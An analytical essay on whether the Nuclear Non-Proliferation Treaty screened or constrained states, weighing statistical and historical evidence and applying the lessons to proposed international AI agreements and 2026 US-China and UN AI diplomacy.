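# What the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty implies for international AI agreements

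## What does the nuclear treaty require, and what is proposed for AI?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Nearly every state belongs to it, about 190 in all. Few members have broken it, and only one has announced its withdrawal. This record makes the treaty an obvious precedent for people who want governments to agree on limits for advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

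Scholars disagree about what the record shows. The treaty may have held back states that would otherwise have built the bomb, or most members may never have meant to build one and so gave up little by signing. An AI treaty on the same model looks much more promising if the nuclear treaty did hold states back.

### The nuclear bargain

The treaty divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. A nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet that definition: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since then.

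Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make nuclear weapons or acquire them from anyone else. They also accept safeguards, which are the declarations, accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Their main obligation on the spread of nuclear weapons is not to transfer them or help others make them.

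In return, the non-nuclear states get access to peaceful nuclear technology, which the treaty describes as an "inalienable right", and a weak promise of disarmament. Kutchesfahani (2018), in *THE NPT AT 50*, traces the weakness to the negotiations. Brazil, India, Mexico and Sweden pressed hardest for a disarmament clause. India and Sweden wanted it tied to specific measures, including a freeze on weapons production, and Romania also wanted specific steps, but the United States and the Soviet Union refused. Mexico then proposed the wording that survived, an obligation to "pursue negotiations in good faith". The clause sets no deadline, names nobody to verify progress and has no penalty for failure. Argentina's ambassador called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed". The non-nuclear states also asked for guarantees against nuclear attack, but no article of the treaty provides them.

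Nuclear arsenals eventually shrank by about 85 percent from a Cold War peak of about 64,000 weapons. Kutchesfahani partly credits the treaty. But the decline began only in 1988, eighteen years after the treaty took effect and just as the Cold War was ending, so the treaty's contribution may have been small.

A member may leave the treaty by giving the UN Security Council three months' notice and its reasons. The withdrawal clause sets no penalty for a state that leaves and then builds weapons, as North Korea did after 2003.

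The small number of nuclear states needs explaining. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 of them in the 1970s. Kutchesfahani gives the forecast as 21 additional countries within a decade, which would have made 25 with the four that had already tested a weapon. Today there are nine: the five that the treaty recognises; India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined it; and North Korea. By Kutchesfahani's count, more than 50 states could have pursued the bomb but decided against it.

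Kennedy's warning of 25 nuclear states is a poor estimate of what would have happened without the treaty, because he gave it to win support for a different agreement, a ban on nuclear tests. The difference between 25 and today's nine is therefore not a reliable measure of what the treaty achieved. The forecast shows that well-informed people expected many more nuclear states, but not why they were wrong.

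### Screening and constraint

Suppose a manager asks the hundred people in an office to sign a pledge not to smoke. Ninety-five sign, and a year later ninety-four of them are not smoking. That 99 percent compliance rate is the same however many of them smoked beforehand. If ninety of the signers had never smoked, the pledge can have made at most four people quit. If forty smoked when they signed, thirty-nine have stopped, and the pledge begins to look effective.

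In the first office, the pledge has mainly worked by screening. A treaty screens states when those that join are the ones that would have complied anyway. In the second office, the pledge may have worked by constraint, although a rise in cigarette prices would leave the same record. A treaty constrains a state when it makes the state act differently than it would have without the treaty. To tell screening from constraint, we have to know or guess how the signers would have behaved if nobody had asked them to sign, which we can't learn by counting members and violations.

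Screening and constraint can also both apply to the same person. Someone who has never smoked might readily sign a pledge not to, then be tempted during a bad year and abstain because of the pledge. A state's intentions can likewise change after it joins a treaty, for example because it has a new government or a neighbour has turned hostile. A treaty whose members all joined willingly may therefore still restrain some of them later.

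At first sight, the NPT's membership looks like the result of screening, since the states that most wanted nuclear weapons are outside the treaty. Kutchesfahani, who defends the treaty, fairly presents the sceptics' question of why it should forbid weapons to states when many of them do not want any. The reply is that a treaty which prevents further proliferation has great value. That is no doubt true, but the sceptics are asking whether the NPT does prevent proliferation.

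### What governments have agreed on AI

Nothing like the NPT exists for AI. The most important arrangements so far are between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, and date from autumn 2026.

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, he and President Donald Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, calls them a dialogue on artificial intelligence in its bulletin *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear at the time which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would have to tell the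 other.

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and so reduce the danger of accidental escalation. They include no verification or enforcement, and they leave both countries as free to innovate as before. Lonergan's conclusion that they are not arms control seems right. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected the talks to go somewhat further and include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. But according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

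The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This would widen the two countries' 2024 agreement that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

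The evidence for the November understanding is thin. It comes from a television interview with Bessent, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the same meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes only a general remark by Xi that AI should always remain under human control and does not mention military decisions. The understanding also did not ease the competition. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. Trump had warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

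The United Nations has made more ambitious proposals. On 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to back it with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The proposed framework includes shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise put these into practice (UN News, carried by allAfrica, 2026). The next day, Guterres spoke to the Security Council of common baselines for frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time) and common methods to verify their risks. He also compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said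 earned public trust because governments held the makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

So far, Guterres has only asked states to begin discussions. He said the purpose was not to stop innovation, and he leaves office at the end of December. Some governments and companies have also signed a declaration of principles, the Paris Call.

These arrangements do not limit AI development. No government has promised in any of them to train a smaller model, delay the next one, admit foreign inspectors to a data centre or give up any capability. The nuclear parallel for the incident channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which restricted neither side's arsenal.

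### Three kinds of agreement

Proposals for going further differ in whom they would bind, and to what. Much confusion comes from treating them as one thing.

The mildest proposals are shared rules on use, under which governments agree that nobody will do certain things with AI but everyone remains free to build it. The November understanding is of this kind, if it is as Bessent described it. So are many of the military AI proposals covered in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review by a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University. Because inspectors would struggle to verify a broad ban on software, these proposals tend to call for limits on specific, well-defined military capabilities.

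Like the NPT, other proposed agreements would keep dangerous capabilities from spreading to new states, and some borrow openly from nuclear history. Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s. Under this proposal, participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of essential inputs, above all advanced chips, to states that stayed out. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", which would combine a limited spread of advanced AI with norms on its use and a way to share its benefits. In both schemes, as in the NPT, outsiders or latecomers accept restrictions and receive something in exchange.

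The most demanding agreements would limit the leading states themselves. They might cap the computing power used to train any single model, halt certain kinds of training, or assign the most dangerous work to an international body. These agreements also have different nuclear precedents. One is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to give an international organisation a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities, which the Soviet Union rejected. Others are the later treaties in which Washington and Moscow cut their own missiles and warheads.

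The NPT's good record is almost entirely a record of the middle sort of agreement. Its firm obligations fall on states that had no nuclear weapons when they joined, while the five that had them promised to negotiate. In AI, the capabilities that most worry those who want a similar treaty belong to the leaders in the field. According to allAfrica, Guterres said in Barbados that two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity to turn AI into a weapon. An agreement that bound only the other 190 or so states would not restrict the most advanced AI.

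### What the nuclear comparison is used for

Researchers have drawn on nuclear history in work on AI for about a decade. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that did so explicitly, and found 43 that met the review's criteria. They cover four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology (in the nuclear case, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failure of the first plans for international control), strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation inside one country.

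Critics of the comparison argue that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. They add that software is hard to detect, private companies lead the research, progress is fast, and no event has produced agreement on the dangers as Hiroshima did. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that they matter less than the critics suppose, because few writers who make the comparison are looking for a nuclear institution to copy. The review finds three other uses for the comparison.

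First, the nuclear comparison supplies concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, rework the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no state dares to seek dominance through AI because its rivals could attack the infrastructure it would need. Second, nuclear history provides warnings. Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and argues that key AI ideas would leak even under that level of security and that rivals would stay close behind. Many of the works on an "IAEA for AI" also give warnings, based on the differences between the two technologies. Third, the comparison widens the range of policies that people are prepared to discuss. Governments in the 1940s seriously considered handing the most powerful technology of their time to an international body,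 so a similar proposal for AI is at least conceivable.

The review probably makes the comparison look somewhat more useful than it is, because Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case and works that made no recommendations for AI. An author who thought the comparison worthless would likely write one of these. The three uses also depend to different degrees on getting the history right. A concept can be helpful, and a bold plan inspiring, even if the NPT never changed any state's behavior, but a warning or recommendation drawn from the treaty is only as reliable as the account of cause and effect behind it.

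## How much nuclear restraint did the treaty cause?

None of the treaty's roughly 185 non-nuclear members has nuclear weapons, while four states outside it do. This contrast doesn't show how much the treaty restrained anyone, because it could be almost the same if the only states that joined were those that already had no plans to build nuclear weapons.

Since the early 2000s, political scientists have tried to work around this problem with statistics, while others have studied the histories of individual countries. Their work makes it likely that the treaty restrained some states, but nobody has shown how many.

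### Three types of member

Danny Bressler's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies think tank, distinguishes three types of state that join the treaty. We can call them willing, reluctant and regretful.

Willing states never wanted nuclear weapons. They join gladly because they get access to civilian nuclear technology, avoid the scorn of countries that want everyone to sign, and give up nothing they had planned to do. Reluctant states were planning to seek nuclear weapons but join anyway because their allies press them to, they want the technology, or they fear becoming outcasts. After joining, they face inspections, and sanctions or even an attack if inspectors find a violation. Regretful states joined under one government, but a later government wants nuclear weapons and wishes its predecessor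 had never signed. The new leaders are free to withdraw, but expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans to the countries most likely to stop them.

The treaty makes no difference to whether a willing state builds nuclear weapons, but it may determine whether a reluctant or regretful state does. If we could tell the types apart, we could roughly estimate the treaty's effect by counting the reluctant and regretful states that never built a bomb. But a reluctant state has good reason to pass itself off as willing, because admitting its reluctance would attract suspicion. Other governments may also suspect a state that never had any interest in the bomb.

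Bressler describes two experiments that would show how much restraint the treaty caused. In one, we would rerun history without the treaty and see which countries built weapons. In the other, a lottery would decide which countries joined, so that members and non-members differed only by luck. Since neither is possible, Bressler thinks the treaty's effect may be what the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a fundamentally unidentified question. This means the suspected cause is so entangled with other factors that nobody can separate them using the kind of data that exists. Data on ten times as many countries would not help if they also chose whether to join for reasons they kept to themselves.

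There is good evidence that states sorted themselves this way. Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar studied when and why countries joined between 1968 and 2000. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, considers their study arguably the most careful statistical work on the subject. Countries in safe surroundings joined relatively quickly, as did those that would have found it technically or economically difficult to build a bomb. Countries with more to lose by giving up the option tended to join late. In most years, therefore, the members were already a safer group than the outsiders, and anyone who simply compared the two would mistake that existing difference for an effect of the treaty.

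The same finding weakens the view that the treaty only screened its members. Nearly all the latecomers eventually joined, so the membership includes countries that gave up something significant by signing, although some of them may have lost interest in the bomb by then.

The data are poor whatever method researchers use. Governments hide their weapons programmes, so researchers disagree about which countries had one and when each programme began and ended. There are also few cases. If a study includes ten programmes and a newly opened archive shows that two were never serious, the study loses a fifth of its cases. Bressler notes that small changes of this kind can reverse a study's conclusions.

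### The best available estimate

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most serious attempt to solve the selection problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used data for 1970 to 2000 to compare members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join.

They compared countries in single years, such as Egypt in 1975. For each of these country-years, they estimated the probability that the country would have ratified the NPT. To do this, they needed a measure of how willing the country was to commit itself, and Lupu had already devised one for human rights treaties. In *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, Lupu (2013) used ideal-point estimation, which infers people's preferences from their choices. Researchers often use it to place legislators on a political scale according to their votes. Lupu treated a state's decisions to join or stay out of treaties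 as its votes. States with similar records end up close together on the scale, and a state's position helps to predict whether it will join another treaty.

Fuhrmann and Lupu then paired country-years that were closely alike in this and other measured respects, except that one country belonged to the NPT and the other did not. Finally, they ran a regression on the matched sample to estimate how much membership changed a country's chance of seeking or acquiring nuclear weapons.

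They found a significant restraining effect on both. Bressler reports that the estimated chance of a country pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it, which is about five-sixths lower for members.

Over ten years, a country outside the treaty has about a 50 percent chance of making at least one attempt, compared with 11 percent for a country inside it. These figures assume that each year is independent, so a yearly chance of *p* becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^10.

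These numbers are too high to describe an average country, whether inside or outside the treaty. At these rates, a hundred countries outside it would produce about fifty weapons programmes every decade. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt, whose figures Potter cites, counted only 36 countries that had engaged in any nuclear weapons activity since the nuclear age began. A hundred members would produce eleven programmes a decade, but Bressler names five members that tried to cheat in half a century.

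Matching probably explains much of the discrepancy. Countries that were practically certain to join have no close counterparts outside the treaty, so the comparison rests mostly on countries whose membership was in real doubt, and these often had some reason to want weapons. The conversion from yearly to ten-year figures may also exaggerate. Weapons programmes last for years, and to the extent that the yearly figures reflect continuing programmes rather than new ones, fewer countries would start a programme within a decade than the formula implies.

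A more serious worry is that matching removes only the differences that somebody has measured. A hidden factor, such as a leader's private wish for a bomb, may make a country both less likely to join the treaty and more likely to seek weapons. Countries that look alike in the data could still differ in that factor, which would make the treaty seem more effective than it was. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how strong such a factor would have to be to overturn their result, and Bressler reports that it would have to be quite strong to change the direction of the effect.

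That is reassuring about the direction of the treaty's effect, but much less so about its size. A weaker hidden factor could account for most of the gap between 6.65 and 1.14 percent and still leave the treaty with some restraining effect. The factor most likely to be missing is the desire for nuclear weapons, which governments conceal and which their record on other treaties may not reveal. Outsiders can easily misjudge it. In 1957 American intelligence thought Sweden was likely to produce its first nuclear weapons in about 1961, but by the time of the NPT negotiations Sweden was among the countries pressing hardest for disarmament.

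Bressler concludes that the study gives the most credible statistical answer so far, but that we still can't be sure the treaty caused the difference. This seems fair.

### The other statistical studies

Fuhrmann and Lupu also tallied the results of 13 earlier quantitative studies. Six found that NPT membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

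The narrow balance of studies against the treaty does not settle whether it worked, because the studies draw on the same small set of nuclear programmes and so are far from independent. With so few cases, a study can also easily miss a real effect. "No significant relationship" often means only that the researchers could not rule out chance.

The treaty's defenders should still be somewhat troubled that half of these studies found no clear benefit. If safe countries are the first to join, an ordinary comparison should make the treaty look more effective than it was. Small samples may fully explain the result, or the treaty may have had two effects that partly cancelled out. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, whose 2007 study Potter summarises, found that members were only slightly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They concluded that the spread of nuclear technology, which the treaty encourages,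 offset the treaty's restraining influence.

*Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), by Jeffrey Kaplow, a political scientist at William & Mary, is more recent and supports the same conclusion. Kaplow found that membership adds to a country's nuclear latency, its underlying ability to build a weapon quickly. Such a country is closer to having a bomb than it would have been without the treaty, even if it doesn't intend to build one. A count of weapons programmes leaves out this added danger, which a full account of the treaty's effect would have to subtract from whatever restraint the treaty produced.

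The studies also disagree about which stage of a weapons programme the treaty affects. Philipp Bleek found that signing had no effect on whether countries started programmes, but that members which started one were less likely to finish it. Fuhrmann and Lupu found an effect on both the pursuit and the acquisition of weapons. If Bleek is right, the treaty is useful mainly because building a bomb takes long enough for a programme to fail. It would then be a poor model for any technology that a state could develop quickly.

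### The sceptics' case

Other scholars have studied the histories of particular countries, and many of them doubt that the treaty mattered much. Richard Betts argued that the NPT is an effect of non-proliferation rather than a cause.

Etel Solingen reached a similar conclusion from studying nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East. Most of those that stayed non-nuclear, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, had chosen to do so before they ratified the treaty. Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued nuclear weapons after joining. Solingen thinks domestic politics explains this pattern better than the treaty does. Governments whose supporters depend on trade and foreign investment tend to avoid nuclear programmes, which would put both at risk.

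Jacques Hymans argues that only an unusual combination of fear and nationalist pride drives a leader to seek the bomb, so the treaty appears successful mainly because "few state leaders have desired the things it prohibits". He adds that if the treaty were so important, there would have been far more proliferation before most countries joined it.

Potter found some support for the sceptics in his own research on Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991 and gave them up. The NPT had only a secondary influence on these decisions. Ukraine's leaders were more afraid of economic collapse and of losing Crimea, and nuclear weapons would have helped with neither. The Belarusian leader, Stanislav Shushkevich, was a nuclear physicist who thought the weapons immoral and unnecessary. Kazakhstan fits the sceptics' account less well. Its leaders were receptive to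 the American argument that the future of their civilian nuclear industry depended on giving up the weapons. This is essentially the NPT's bargain.

These arguments are weaker than they first appear. Potter's main complaint is that Solingen and Hymans rely on only 13 countries between them, too few to establish that the treaty had little effect. The slow proliferation of the 1950s and 1960s, which Hymans cites, is also a poor guide to what would have happened later without a treaty, because building a bomb was much harder in those decades. Dozens of countries have the money and skill today, but far fewer did in 1960.

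Solingen's point about timing is the best of them, but it explains only why governments first decided against the bomb, not why they kept to that decision. Potter directed a project that studied 13 countries, partly to forecast what they would do if another state left the treaty. It found that in several of them, including Japan and South Korea, the treaty had a significant indirect effect by strengthening the position of officials who opposed nuclear weapons. Maria Rost Rublee similarly found that Japan and Egypt built bureaucracies and budgets around the commitment, which made it harder to abandon. Solingen disputes Rublee's reading of these cases, but it is quite possible that Japan decided against the bomb for economic reasons and that the treaty later made the decision more durable.

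These country studies give mixed evidence. In Australia, Iran, Syria, Venezuela and Yugoslavia, the same project found that the treaty mattered less than people often assume.

Lawrence Scheinman reviewed the research in 1990 and observed that in virtually every case, something other than the NPT could explain a country's nuclear decision. He still called the treaty a necessary but not sufficient condition for non-proliferation. "Necessary" seems too strong, since plenty of countries had refrained from building the bomb before the treaty existed. But the other explanations don't rule out that the treaty mattered. Governments rarely make a major decision for a single reason, so a historian who looks for another reason will nearly always find one, whether or not it would have been enough by itself.

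### Did inspections make the difference?

The sceptics also point out that the treaty has no enforcement mechanism of its own. They argue that no government will comply with it when national survival is at stake.

Bressler (2021), in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, replies that the treaty matters because it produces information. The treaty does not punish violators itself, but its safeguards make other governments more likely to learn of a violation in time to respond with sanctions or force. Bressler's main examples are North Korea and Iran, where inspections helped reveal what the governments were doing.

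Inspectors have also missed a great deal, including Iraq's secret programme before 1991 and most of the facts about a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. After the Iraqi failure, the IAEA began looking for undeclared activities as well as checking what countries declared. Despite these gaps, no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty's safeguards. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test. Its government apparently preferred to work without inspectors, which suggests that they were at least an inconvenience.

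If inspections are likely to expose a programme, some governments will decide not to start one. This deterrent effect could be the treaty's most important achievement, but it is the hardest to prove, because a country that gives up the idea for fear of being caught leaves the same record as a country that never had the idea. Bressler concedes this, but thinks that, on balance, the evidence suggests the treaty constrained proliferation to some extent. Without the treaty, there would probably have been more proliferation, or at least it would have been easier to do and harder to stop.

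Potter accepts that safeguards could exist without the NPT. The IAEA is older than the treaty, and some regional agreements require comprehensive safeguards without mentioning the NPT. But Potter considers it extremely doubtful that such a strict global system would have developed without the treaty. This is plausible, because a country is more likely to admit inspectors if nearly all its neighbours have to do the same.

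Bressler's argument explains how the treaty could have restrained reluctant and regretful states. We still don't know how many such states there were, and we can't infer the number from the discovery of a few cheats. Potter concludes from the statistics and country studies together that the treaty appears both to constrain states and to screen them.

### States that comply if others do

Some countries fit none of Bressler's three types. They would rather not have nuclear weapons but would want them if their rivals did. Whether they need restraining depends on what they expect other countries to do.

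Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* centres its explanation on such countries. Kaplow argues that states are reluctant to renounce nuclear weapons without some assurance that others will do the same, so they join when the treaty and the institutions around it seem to be working. He illustrates this with Australia's and Switzerland's decisions to ratify, then tests it on data for the whole membership. If he is right, many members gave up a weapon that they might have wanted in a more dangerous world.

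The same reasoning applies after a country has joined. In the book's chapter *Compliance*, Kaplow (2022) writes that each member is willing to comply only as long as others do, and that the treaty's recent record is the best evidence of whether they will. Members are therefore more likely to comply after years with few violations, and more likely to cheat if cheating is widespread. Kaplow finds this pattern in Japan's deliberations about nuclear weapons and in statistics on weapons programmes among members. In an earlier working paper, Kaplow (2014) argued that the record matters most where a state's own interests depend heavily on whether others comply.

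The statistical part of this argument faces the same objection as all the others. Violations may be rare in some periods because few governments want nuclear weapons then, perhaps because the world is calmer, and that would explain both the good record and the continued compliance. The Japanese case helps because documents can show what worried officials, but it covers only one country.

If Kaplow is even partly right, comparisons between members and non-members miss part of the treaty's effect. Suppose the treaty keeps one country from building a bomb, and its neighbour, which never joined, then feels no need for one either. The treaty has restrained both countries, but Fuhrmann and Lupu's method would count the neighbour's restraint as what happens without a treaty. Their estimate may therefore be too low, although hidden differences between members and non-members may make it too high.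 There is no good way to tell which error is larger.

### How much of this can carry over to AI?

The NPT probably kept some countries from seeking nuclear weapons they would otherwise have sought. Advocates of an AI treaty can fairly cite this against the claim that states only sign treaties that require what they already intended to do. But it would be wrong to apply Fuhrmann and Lupu's five-sixths figure to AI, since it is uncertain even for the countries and years it describes.

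Treaties also differ widely in their effects. Lupu applied the same general method to three human rights treaties and found that the convention on discrimination against women had significantly improved women's rights, while the convention against torture and the covenant on civil and political rights had no notable effect on the practices they cover. These results make the NPT estimate somewhat more believable, because they show that the method does not produce a positive result for every treaty. But if treaties in the same field can differ this much, one success in nuclear arms control is a weak basis for predicting how an AI treaty would perform.

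The NPT also had unusual advantages. Inspectors could look for a scarce physical material, weapons programmes usually took years, and for much of the period the two superpowers wanted their own allies to comply. Bressler doubts that superpower pressure alone explains the treaty's effect, because France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War and the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. But he acknowledges that researchers still have much to learn about why it works and when it might stop working. For AI, this gap matters more than the lack of a precise estimate, because an AI treaty would have only some of the NPT's advantages and the statistics do not show which ones it needs.

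## Would an AI treaty mostly attract states that were not going to race?

It probably would. Racing means developing frontier AI systems as fast as possible to get or stay ahead of rivals, and few of the world's 190 or so states are in a position to do that. Any treaty with a large membership will therefore consist mainly of states that were not planning to race. It could still be worth having if it changes what one or two of the racing states do, or if the other members can make racing harder.

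### Why perfect compliance can be a bad sign

By the early 1990s, several scholars had noticed that states keep most of their treaty promises even though few treaties carry serious penalties. They concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom agreed that compliance was high, but argued that this was because states mostly sign treaties that require little of them.

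A treaty's depth is the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If Austria and Switzerland renounced aircraft carriers, compliance would be perfect but depth would be zero, because neither country would have built any. Depth also raises the temptation to cheat, since a state gains more by breaking a rule when its rivals are giving up something valuable to keep it. A deep treaty therefore needs strong penalties, and a treaty that gets perfect compliance without any is probably shallow.

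By this reasoning, an AI treaty with no penalties and no violations in its first five years would be weak evidence that AI treaties work. But good compliance alone doesn't prove that a treaty is shallow, and the same treaty can be shallow for one member and deep for another, as the NPT was in requiring almost nothing of Iceland but a great deal of South Korea.

The best-known attempt to test with data whether treaties constrain the states that join them concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted it were less likely to impose such restrictions, and took this as evidence that the legal commitment constrained them. Jana von Stein replied in 2005, in *Do Treaties Constrain or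 Screen?*, that countries tended to accept the article when they were already able to comply. The Fund advised them to lift their restrictions first. When von Stein used a statistical model that allowed for unobserved reasons for accepting the article, most of the apparent effect disappeared.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins responded the same year by comparing signers with similar non-signers, and found that most of the effect remained. They also argued that von Stein's result depended on strong assumptions about the hidden factors, and that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time.

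Simmons and Hopkins are right that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members. But their matching method, like Fuhrmann and Lupu's, can't correct for unobserved differences between signers and non-signers, so von Stein's worry remains. The dispute is discouraging for anyone who hopes to evaluate an AI treaty statistically, because the monetary case was easy by comparison. The IMF keeps records on well over a hundred countries, and a restriction on payments is much easier to observe than a secret training run.

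### What it costs to bring a state in

If the same treaty is shallow for some states and deep for others, we should be able to predict who joins. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) makes such a prediction by treating the NPT as a purchase. The buyers are the nuclear powers, led by the United States and the Soviet Union, which want other states to give up the right to build the bomb. The sellers are pairs of local rivals, such as Brazil and Argentina. Each rival would most like to be the only one of the pair with the bomb and most fears being the only one without it.

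Let *z* stand for the intensity of a pair's rivalry and *c* for the cost of building weapons. A state that gives up the bomb then sacrifices *z* − *c*. The buyers can offer a reward *a* for joining, threaten a penalty *d* for staying out, and threaten another penalty *s* for members caught cheating. A cheat escapes detection with probability *q*. In the version of the model closest to the NPT, a state joins and keeps its word when

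*a* = *z* − *c* − *d* and *s* = (*z* − *c*) × *q*/(1 − *q*) + *d*.

Suppose a state's sacrifice is 6 and the penalty for staying out is 2, so the reward for joining must be 4. The penalty for cheating must then be 8 if cheats escape half the time, and 26 if they escape four times in five. As monitoring gets worse, the necessary penalty quickly becomes too large to threaten plausibly.

The second equation also implies that when the buyers raise the penalty for staying out, they have to raise the penalty for cheating too. Verdier's explanation is that pressure brings in states that would rather not have joined, and these are harder to keep from cheating. There should therefore be more attempted cheating under an AI treaty that attracted states that would otherwise have raced than under one that attracted only states that were not going to race.

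The model also explains why one set of terms does not suit every state. A single treaty saves the buyers from negotiating with each state separately, but terms generous enough for South Korea would give Senegal far more than it needs. The buyers give up the least by offering a modest treaty to all and adding side deals for states that need more. They leave out states that would require more than their restraint is worth, and penalise them instead.

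Verdier finds all these cases in nuclear history. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco joined quickly on the treaty's terms. South Korea needed a side deal. When it planned to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium, the United States threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor and promised to maintain its military presence in South Korea. The purchase fell through. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

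Sweden joined on the treaty's terms alone, although it kept a weapons programme until 1972. In 1963 its prime minister had told the Americans that Sweden could build a bomb fairly quickly and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. A state able to build a bomb can therefore be persuaded to join without extra inducements, provided that the treaty also binds the neighbour it worries about.

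Data on when countries ratified the NPT mostly fit the model. At any given time, a country in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour was 41 percent less likely to ratify than a similar country without one. A superpower's promise of defence raised the rate of ratification by 71 percent. This did not hold for members of the Rio Pact, the inter-American defence treaty, and Verdier cannot explain why. Richer and more populous countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, took longer to ratify.

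States also ratified the treaty at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991, when exporters of nuclear technology had stopped coordinating their controls. Verdier attributes the slump to the weaker penalty for staying out. This may be right, but the recovery coincided with the end of the Cold War, and the data can't separate the two explanations. These tests also explain only who joined and when, so they don't measure restraint.

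Some of the reasons states join treaties are hard to describe as an exchange. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, groups the scholarly explanations into national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that come with the treaty, and domestic politics. Herzog adds that every state gives something up by renouncing nuclear weapons, because none can foresee its security needs decades ahead. If so, this applies even to states that were unlikely to build them, such as Iceland.

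### Who would sign what

The United States and China lead in AI. A few other countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, have companies or laboratories that train capable models and might try to catch up.

A larger group of countries supplies the race without leading it. Taiwan makes most cutting-edge chips, South Korea makes much of the memory used with them, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print their circuits. Others, such as Norway and the United Arab Emirates, host large data centres or are building them. The great majority of countries have neither a frontier programme nor an important place in the supply chain, and we can call these bystanders.

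Different kinds of agreement would attract different members. Nearly every state, including the leaders in AI, should accept rules on the use of AI, such as the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described, as long as the rules forbid only things that no government badly wants to do. Compliance would then be excellent, but it would be little evidence that the rules had changed what governments did.

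An agreement to stop the spread of dangerous capabilities would suit the leaders, who would be the buyers in Verdier's account. Bystanders would join in return for access to AI services. The suppliers and hosts would give up sales and investment, so many would want side deals. The most likely holdouts are countries that can't accept permanent dependence on American or Chinese AI. India and France are plausible candidates, since both built nuclear weapons outside the NPT and France joined only in 1992. Taiwan would be an awkward case because it is the most important chipmaker but most governments do not recognise it as a state, so an ordinary treaty might not let it join.

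If the agreement limited the leading AI states, states outside the race would gladly sign, because the burden would fall on others. The United States and China would have the most to give up, and no outside power is rich or strong enough to pay or pressure them into joining. They might still join if each would accept limits on condition that the other did, in which case we should expect either both to join or neither.

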